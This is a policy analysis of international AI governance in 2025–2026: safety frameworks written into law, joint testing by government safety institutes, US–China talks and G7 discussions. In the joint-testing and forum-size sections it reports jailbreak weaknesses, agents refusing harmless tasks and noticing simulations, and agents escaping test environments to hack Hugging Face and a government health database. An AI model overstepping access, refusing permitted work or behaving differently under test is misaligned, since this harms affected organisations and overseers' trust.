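The EU and California have since made parts of the Seoul promises mandatory. The EU used the AI Act, whose Code of Practice is voluntary, and California used SB 53, a 2025 law for large frontier developers.

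| Promise in Seoul | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria | Publish a framework on the company's website and comply with it (section 22757.12) |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (II) | Define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached (measure 4.1) | Describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk (section 22757.12) |
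| Share information with governments (VII) | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (commitment 9) | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent (section 22757.13) |

New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to report incidents, but it generally gives them only 72 hours. The incident rules go well beyond the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to share information "as appropriate", with no deadline.

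The EU code's clause on thresholds is the closest match to the Seoul text. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk and other factors, and says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. In the EU code, thresholds must be based on capabilities, may also use risk estimates and other measures, and must be measurable. The EU clause may well draw on the Seoul text, but both could also have taken the idea from the companies' earlier frameworks.

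The laws would probably have come anyway. The EU's AI Act already called for a code, and in February 2024 California legislators had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last only until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so even before the Seoul summit, both the companies and the American government expected regulation.

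The summit may have made these particular rules easier to pass, though that is a smaller contribution than causing them. A legislator who wanted to require safety frameworks in early 2024 could point to two or three AI companies that had one. A year later twelve did, in several countries and kinds of business, and it was much harder for a company to argue that writing one was impractical. Stronger evidence would be a committee report or an early draft that cites the Seoul commitments as a reason for a clause.

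The law adds consequences that the promises lacked. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Mistral has signed the EU code, so if it has a model powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, it will owe the AI Office the kind of document it never published for the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also signed the code, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

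However, a law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break, such as a statement that they "may" pause, which they can never violate. Anthropic published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with the new laws, and Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. If regulators hold the company only to the new framework, its more ambitious promises will remain voluntary.

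According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Four of the five are the ones that weakened their pledges to pause. So far, legal pressure seems to have led companies to explain in more detail how they assess danger, but not to make firmer promises about what they will do when they find it.

### The New Delhi commitments

Companies made two new voluntary promises at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first is to publish anonymised and aggregated information about how people use their AI systems. India's electronics and IT ministry wants this to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The second concerns testing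 how well models work in different languages and cultural settings. The aim is to make AI more widely accessible, according to IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*.

Both could be useful. A labour ministry planning training courses would like to know whether accountants in its country use AI to check their work or to do all of it, and only the AI companies have that information. Speakers of less common languages would benefit if a developer found out before release that its model gives poor medical advice in their language.

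The participants in the New Delhi commitments are harder to identify than those in the Seoul commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names four Indian participants, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, but describes the rest only as "global frontier AI firms". The Seoul commitments came with a list of names, so METR could say exactly who had failed to publish.

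No joint report appears to have been published under either commitment since February. Individual companies may have published relevant figures, but some were already releasing studies of how people use their products before the summit, so a new study would not show that the promise had any effect. The commitment would make more difference if companies agreed on common categories, so that a ministry could add up the figures from several AI systems.

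Critics of the New Delhi summit object most to what it left out, and their complaint also applies to the companies' promises. Nolan calls these promises a pair of safety commitments, but neither commits companies to setting a danger threshold, testing whether their models could help with biological weapons, or holding back a risky model. Both the summits and the companies' promises have moved away from severe risks, a shift the Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces.

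The commitment on languages could still improve safety if companies interpret it broadly. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may agree to it in a language that its developers tested less. A company would miss this problem if it checked only the quality of the model's answers in that language, but might find it before someone else does if it also checked what the model refuses to do.

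## Whether the joint research and testing outlast the meetings

In June 2025, testers from eight countries and the EU published the results of a joint exercise in which they put risky requests to two AI models in ten languages. The models' safeguards usually worked slightly less well in languages other than English. The testers came from AI safety institutes and similar government offices, which keep working between summits. If the summits have had a lasting effect on how governments behave, it should show in these institutes, the network that connects them and the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

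### How the institutes have changed

The taskforce that became Britain's institute started in April 2023 with £100 million. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2026 the next prime minister, Andy Burnham, closed the technology department that housed the institute and moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It has now operated under three prime ministers. By February 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, the kind of access that companies had been slow to give after Bletchley.

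The American institute is in much worse shape. It is part of NIST, the government's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. Since October 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a new director lost the job in April within days, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

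The White House has also drawn the centre closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a news report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope the move will bring it more attention and money.

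Most of the other members of the network started later, with modest resources.

| Member | Start of its institute | Known resources |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | About eight times the American budget |
| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024, by renaming a centre founded in 2022 | S$10 million a year |
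| European Union | May 2024 (AI Office) | – |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff planned |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| France | January 2025 | – |
| Australia | Announced in November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Kenya | No details announced | – |

In Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed on the idea of a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Germany and Italy had supported the idea but are not separate members, while Kenya joined. The same ten members were still listed in July 2026. Neither China nor India is a member, although India announced its own institute in January 2025.

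In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities. Dropping the word "safety" must also have made membership easier for an American administration that had already removed it from its own institute's name.

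The US government sees a national benefit in belonging to the network. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST credits its own centre with founding the network and promises that the centre will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. NIST also wants the work to counter authoritarian influence, which makes an invitation to China unlikely.

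The network doesn't rely on summit hosts to schedule its meetings, so a host that drops safety from a summit's programme can't cancel the next one. The network met in Vancouver in July 2025, and it held its San Diego meeting and its July 2026 Seoul meeting alongside large AI research conferences.

### Three rounds of joint testing

The members have tested AI models together three times, and the last round had two separate parts.

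| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a test in 14 languages | Singapore's maths score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after joint debugging |
| Languages, published June 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable |
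| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One closed and one open model | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Pass rates of about 46% and 23% |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | UK, EU, Australia | Two open models | 119 hacking puzzles, ten attempts at each | The set of puzzles mattered more than any setting |

*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, describes how three teams in the pilot ran standard tests on a model that anyone could download and met every week to compare notes. They knew that some of the tests were too easy to reveal much about the model, but they wanted to learn about each other's methods.

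On school maths problems, Singapore first measured an accuracy of 89.9%, while the Americans got 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers, and found that their programs picked out the final answer in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. Correcting this raised Singapore's figure to 96.2%. If Singapore had worked alone, it would have reported that the model got one problem in ten wrong instead of about one in 26.

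Debugging couldn't remove the differences between the countries' scores on the reading test. The model scored 82.7 when the Americans gave it detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step. It scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's, which both used basic instructions. Detailed instructions show what a model can do with help, and basic ones show roughly what a hurried user would get, so none of these scores is a mistake.

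The language exercise needed more people. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts into languages including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore ran the tests, and speakers at each institute then judged the answers in one to three languages. No single institute could easily have done this, since few governments employ AI testers who can read both Farsi and Korean.

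The models were worst at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the two models responded acceptably only about half the time. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, one by about 8 percentage points and the other by about 14.

The institutes also tested using a third AI model to grade the answers. This is much cheaper than paying people, but its grades differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one example, the user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of another man's hair. The human judge rejected an answer that gave practical advice, but the AI grader approved it because it was factual and included a warning.

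Some problems were visible only to people who knew the local law. Canada judged the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

The third round tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower pass rates than in the language exercise. One model's pass rate ranged from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the other's from 14% to 35%. The AI graders also did worse, and the better of the two disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks.

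In some of the tests, an agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to get the tools to work. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English broke down in this way. The agents also appeared to notice at least seven times in English that they were in a simulation, and their behaviour in those cases is a poorer guide to what they would do with somebody's real bank account.

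The cybersecurity part was the most useful for other testers. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that its AI Office was one of the three members that ran these tests, while Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The three teams changed one setting at a time to see what affected an agent's success. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Making ten attempts at each puzzle instead of five hardly reduced the uncertainty, so a tester with little money can make five and halve the cost. A single attempt would be too few, though, because one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set on some attempts and failed them on others.

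The reports on languages and agents list no American participants. Singapore later wrote that it had tested with nine other members, which would have to include the United States, but Seah and colleagues name only eight. Either way, the Americans contributed indirectly, because the cybersecurity teams used a version of the harder puzzles that the American centre had programmed.

### Whether anyone works differently now

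The clearest changes are in the exercises. When they tested agents, the institutes used two AI graders instead of one and recorded more about the quality of each answer. They also hid the AI grades from the human judges because of complaints in the previous round. But they didn't follow all of their own advice. Vij and colleagues had recommended running every test several times, but the fraud and data-leak tests again used a single run for each language and model.

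The Singaporean and South Korean institutes went on to design a new test together, reported in Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They examined whether agents can do ordinary customer-service and office work without revealing sensitive data. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* traces the idea to gaps the testers had noticed in the larger exercise, where the tasks and tools had been too artificial. This is good evidence that members learn from the joint work and that it can lead to further cooperation without a summit.

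No institute appears to have announced that a joint exercise changed how it tests models for its own government. Much of that testing is confidential, so institutes may have made such changes without announcing them. The reports name only models that anyone can download, and methods for testing a company's unreleased system are harder to share.

The network has since turned from joint tests to written guidance, and it does not seem to have run a fourth exercise involving all the members. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points the members agreed on. For example, they agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, state how uncertain the result is, and consider different languages and cultures. The members left five questions open, including how much testers should publish when their methods could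 help someone misuse a model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Singapore, Canada and France have each since written about one of the five.

The network, now called NAAIMES, published its first full guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. It offers a sensible answer to the disagreement over the reading test. It recommends that testers always grade answers in the same way, but lets them adapt their instructions to each model if they want to find out the best it can do. It also recommends checking a sample of AI grades against human judgements, as the results in Japanese and Telugu would suggest.

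These rules may not come from the joint exercises, however, because the members built the document mainly on draft guidance from NIST, which had already covered many of the same topics. If so, other countries have adopted an American practice after discussing it with the Americans, which is closer to exchange than to coordination. The ten members' agreement on one text is still an achievement, since a company testing models in Nairobi can now follow the same steps as one in London.

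The document is also narrow. It is for outside companies and organisations that test models, and it creates no obligations for the institutes. It covers tests that a computer can grade, but not how to interpret the results. It also leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model makes people better at a task. A tester would need most of these missing parts to tell whether a model had crossed the kind of risk threshold that governments discussed in Seoul. The members plan to cover agents next.

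Researchers outside the network know about its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a paper from November 2026, cites the reports on the language and agent exercises. But a citation shows only that someone found the work relevant, and it will take longer to see whether testers adopt the methods.

### Two scientific reports with the same chair

The institutes produce evidence about particular models, while the International AI Safety Report brings together research on general-purpose AI as a whole. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who published the first edition on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. They sorted the risks into malicious use (such as scams and cyberattacks), technical failures, and wider effects on society (such as dependence on a few companies). They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may choose a useless measure if they act before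 the evidence is clear, or act too late if they wait for it.

AI changed too fast for a yearly report, so the experts published a "Key Update" in October 2025 on models that reason at length before answering and on the difficulty of monitoring them. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. TIME reported the day it came out that the United States had withheld its support from the report.

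The experts published their report without US support, which shows that a reluctant government couldn't block it the way it might block a sentence in a declaration. A government can also withhold support without disputing the findings. Its absence still matters, because the United States has authority over most of the leading developers, and a shared account of the risks is less useful if the US government doesn't accept it.

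A second international assessment, the *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, appeared in July 2026, a few days before the first Global Dialogue. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, ranging from the science of AI and its effects on security to health, agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety.

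Both reports cover what AI systems can do, how they might cause serious harm and how people might manage the risks. Both also stress that governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. However, the UN report will probably be more useful to an education or agriculture ministry, and the Bletchley report more useful to a safety institute. The UN panel also works for every member state, including the many that had no part in commissioning the Bletchley report.

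The main drawback of the overlap is that it takes up experts' time. The panel could save some of that time by relying on the safety report for technical risks and concentrating on subjects the report covers less well. Bengio's membership in both groups should make this easier, but it also means that governments shouldn't treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

### What the summits added

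The joint research and testing have lasted well compared with the summits' other results. France and India, which hosted later summits and cared less about frontier risks, let the plan for shared risk thresholds lapse. The international network of AI safety institutes nevertheless kept its ten members through those summits and a change of government in Washington, and the International AI Safety Report has reached a second edition. Unlike a signed declaration, both gave people continuing work to do.

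The strongest reason to doubt the summits' effect is that most of these countries would probably have set up some such body by now even without the summits. Governments that want to buy, regulate or defend themselves against AI systems need people who can test those systems. The British taskforce existed six months before Bletchley, Singapore renamed an existing centre, and Canada announced its institute a month before the Seoul summit. The summits seem to have affected the timing, since Singapore renamed its centre in the month of the Seoul summit and France founded its institute ten days before the Paris one.

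Some joint testing would probably have happened without the summits too. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024, before the Seoul summit, to carry out at least one test together. That agreement seems much less likely to have grown to include Kenya, which has announced no details of an institute but wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise on agents and helped judge the answers in Kiswahili. The summits therefore seem to have done more for the network than for the institutes, and more for the network's smaller members than for Britain or the United States.

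Governments are coordinating, roughly speaking, when they do something they wouldn't do if no other government did it. Agreeing on how to grade a test meets that standard, while founding an institute doesn't. Such an agreement is easy to keep, though, since Singapore lost nothing by correcting its maths score. The network's survival is therefore weak evidence that the same governments would keep an agreement to hold back a profitable or militarily useful system.

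Members can also leave, or stay and do less, and the United States has done some of both. It hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied much of the basis for the guidance, but it did not support the second safety report, and its centre now publishes nothing that other institutes could compare with their own results. The others can continue the work with open models and use what the Americans have already published, such as the code for the hacking puzzles. Britain also has its own agreements with two of the leading American companies. But the other members can't replace the American government's authority over the companies, and Britain's access to unreleased models lasts only as long as the companies allow it.

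## Whether rival powers coordinate at large summits or in smaller talks

China doesn't belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so the network can't settle much between China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI. But Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. An American and a Chinese president have never met at an AI summit. If governments coordinate on frontier AI mainly outside the large summits, these meetings are the obvious place to look for that coordination.

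### What the two governments agreed in Washington

After the May meeting, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials began it in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of a round of trade consultations. The senior figures were Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Bessent said the Americans had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

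After the leaders' summit, the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical. The two countries established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents.

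The American and Chinese accounts of the agreement differ in small ways. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for it. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The White House also promised another exchange "by November", while China promised one "in November". Two governments that can't describe a three-sentence agreement in the same words will probably find it hard to agree on what counts as a dangerous model.

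They haven't yet explained what counts as an incident either. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what the governments would tell each other. Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company escapes from a test and breaks into an American hospital's computers. China might have to call as soon as it suspects an accident, only once it is sure, or only if the Americans could mistake the break-in for an attack. If the channel covers only the last case, it would help prevent a war, but the other country would learn little about accidents.

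The passages on AI set no limits on what developers may build and provide for no inspections. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). He may have been thinking of rules for AI and not counting a channel that Bessent had already proposed.

Trump and Xi also described their positions differently. On the day they met at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Earlier that week, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That rejection is fairly easy to reconcile with the new channel, because a telephone line to Beijing doesn't restrict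 American companies.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, besides the AI channel, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' friendship. For AI, that would require officials who know each other and have practised using the channel before they need it.

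### Shenzhen, and what followed

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the Americans expected to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. So even in this two-country meeting, much of the plan was to exchange good practice, on the same subject as the safety institutes' joint work.

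By 5 December neither government appears to have announced that the November round had taken place. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may have treated their conversations there as the next round. They may instead have met without announcing it, or missed the date.

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much weaker rule. An air-defence gun that shoots down a small drone without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the second.

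The Chinese account doesn't confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention an agreement about military decisions. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on minimum guardrails, but that phrase appears neither in the Chinese account nor in Bessent's reported remarks, so the report is weak evidence of a further deal.

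If Bessent is right, the small meeting achieved something that a larger one had not. Neither country endorsed the A Coruña document on military AI, which also called for human responsibility. But agreeing to one principle in conversation is easier than endorsing 20 in writing. Xi had also already accepted a version of the idea in November 2024, when he agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

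The two countries were competing over AI that same week. Three days before the presidents met, the American Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including rented access to chips in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. He insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition. That may be true of a decision to launch a missile, but a limit on how fast companies develop AI would directly affect the competition.

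The presidents met for about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies that includes both countries, and they also had to discuss trade, Taiwan and Iran. APEC's own work on AI was closer to New Delhi's. At a forum in Chengdu in July, APEC (2026) encouraged members to share experience and exchange best practices, for example on AI infrastructure, and planned a policy dialogue within its existing group on the digital economy. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that the official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings spoke of an "important consensus" on AI. APEC probably contributed to coordination mainly by giving Trump a reason to be in Shenzhen.

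Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so trade will probably take up most of their time. An analyst told Ng that farm trade was an easier subject to start with than AI and chip controls, and that early results there could build trust.

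### Allies at Évian, partners in Shanghai

The G7 has fewer members than the AI summits, and they are mostly close allies, so its leaders might agree more easily. At Évian in June 2026, they held a working lunch on the last day about the safe, rapid and effective deployment of AI. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) lists the expected guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the heads of smaller companies such as Cohere, Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI.

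The other governments had a pressing reason to discuss access to American AI. The week before, the Trump administration had barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern. To comply, Anthropic had suspended both models for all customers. A ministry in Ottawa or Rome that relied on one of them would have lost access through no fault of its own. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

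At the summit, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Such a scheme could give allies some assurance that they would keep their access. It would count as coordination if the allies had to do something in return, such as meeting a common standard for protecting the models from theft. It would also make the line between insiders and outsiders sharper, since each country would know whether it was a trusted partner.

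Even the G7 couldn't agree on everything. Before the Evian summit, the organisers gave up on a final communiqué and instead published nine texts on separate themes. Xinhua's *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026) cites diplomatic sources, quoted by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, who said this was to avoid drawing attention to differences between the United States and its allies. Macron said he had wanted to keep the G7 from becoming a "6+1". It was the second year without a communiqué, although the leaders still made 148 commitments in 2025. Separate texts let governments agree where they can, but leave out what divides them.

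In July 2026 China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Roytburg says it has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times reports that 28 nations formed AI partnerships with China at the Shanghai conference that month, which is probably the same group without China itself. China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies don't dominate it.

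This organisation rivals the AI summits in that a government wanting help with AI can now go to a body with a fixed membership, which the summit series has never had, and doesn't have to negotiate with the Americans there. The members also share a complaint about being denied technology. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September against using safety as a reason to deny it to countries, which Roytburg reads as a criticism of American chip controls. The organisation will be coordinating its members if they bargain together for chips or refuse rules they had no part in writing, but it will be closer to exchanging good practice if it mostly offers training and Chinese models.

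Neither the G7 nor the Chinese organisation includes both the United States and China. Each can make its own members more alike, but this could leave the two groups further apart.

### How size affects an agreement

The forums that dealt with AI in 2026 range from two members to nearly every country in the world.

| Forum | Members | Are both the US and China in it? | Result on AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
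| US–China dialogue | 2 | Yes | Agreement to set up an incident channel |
| G7 | 7, plus the EU | Only the US | Talks on trusted partners and children's safety |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Yes, each with a veto | First briefing on the safety risks of frontier AI |
| APEC | 21 economies | Yes | Statement encouraging exchange of practices |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 | Only China | Launch of the organisation |
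| New Delhi summit | 90 countries endorsed its declaration | Yes | Voluntary declaration |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Yes, though the US took little or no part | Co-chairs' summary |

A calculation shows why texts tend to get weaker as groups grow. Suppose a draft contains a demanding clause, and each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them accept is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of governments, which is 90% for two governments, 70% for seven, 34% for 21 and only about 1% for 90. For an even chance that all 90 accept, the clause has to be mild enough that each government has a 99.2% chance of accepting it, compared with 71% each for two governments.

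Many governments follow an ally, and some sign to avoid being the only one refusing. Their decisions therefore aren't independent, and large groups are more likely to agree than in the calculation. A host can also accept a few refusals, though a rule about frontier AI would lose most of its value if the United States or China refused.

Small groups leave out people who have a stake in the result. On the day the Security Council discussed frontier AI in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this breach and another in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing might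 not have alerted Australia, even though the agent came from an American company and Australia is an American ally.

Two powerful countries may also need other countries' help to carry out an agreement. If the United States and China ever limited the largest training runs, a company could try to rent computing power in a third country. That country would have to check who was using its data centres, and it might refuse if nobody had consulted it about the limit. Legitimacy is therefore partly practical, because governments are more willing to enforce a rule they helped to write.

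One way around the trade-off is to begin with a few countries and let others join. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as moving at three scales (coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal and the UN's universal processes) and suggests that these might eventually converge at the UN. For example, the United States and China could define a serious AI incident, and the Geneva summit could then invite other governments to adopt the definition and take part in the alerts. The two countries would have to accept amendments, though, or other governments would feel they were being told what to do.

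The American government may resist even this, since Michael Kratsios repeated at the Security Council that it objects to global governance of AI. It has still accepted a channel with China, perhaps because nobody else can use that channel to make demands.

### Whether the AI summits prepared the ground

Supporters of the summits can point out that the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, two weeks before their leaders met near San Francisco. Fudan University traces the current talks to that meeting and to a first round of dialogue in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. Bletchley had also shown that China could join a Western government's discussion of AI safety without much difficulty, which may have made direct talks less awkward.

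The summits may also have supplied some of the content. Bessent talked about testing models before release, which few governments did before the institutes were founded in 2023. An American official can now draw on agreed methods and several years of test results when talking to Chinese counterparts. Roytburg adds that Xi's remarks on human control echoed speakers at the Security Council the day before, including Yoshua Bengio, whose scientific report began at Bletchley.

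The case against is stronger on several points. Leaders' meetings take months to arrange, so Biden and Xi would almost certainly have met in 2023 without Bletchley. China didn't take the language about human control from Bletchley either, because it had already used it in its own AI initiative in October 2023. According to the Fudan analysis, the first round grew out of diplomatic and scientific contacts, but the trade negotiators now handle AI because they already meet often and have a stable channel. Bessent and He Lifeng therefore didn't need the New Delhi summit to make contact.

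The gap between the rounds is even stronger evidence against the idea that the summits drove the bilateral talks. The official dialogue apparently stopped after May 2024 and resumed only in September 2026. Both governments attended the Paris and New Delhi summits in between, and at least one of those should have revived the talks if summits were driving them. The talks resumed after the presidents had begun to repair relations damaged by a trade war.

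According to Asia Times, commentators in China have also suggested that the American government wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, especially after the partnerships formed in Shanghai in July. But the presidents had agreed on a dialogue in May, so the Shanghai conference and the Hugging Face attack can each explain only some of the later urgency.

The AI summits most likely made the subject familiar to both governments but had little to do with their decision to start talking again. The talks therefore depend on trade. Negotiators can offer chips or tariff cuts in return for a promise on AI, which they can't do at an AI summit. But if the tariff truce collapses, the AI dialogue may end too, even if both countries still consider it useful.

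### The proposals to pace AI development

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asks for much more than a telephone line. It asks the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The tools would give governments the option to slow development if they need to.

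Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined the calls for a slowdown in September. Roytburg reports that he proposed three steps to the Security Council. Countries would begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to check each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman also asked the Council for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

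In November, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

No single forum could deliver all of this.

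| Proposal | Who could deliver it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory assessments, outside testing and power to block training | The US Congress, for American companies | Chinese developers would not be covered |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Congress first, then the US–China dialogue | Each country would want to check that the other was waiting |
| Tools for pacing AI development | Safety institutes, with Chinese scientists | China is outside the institutes' network |
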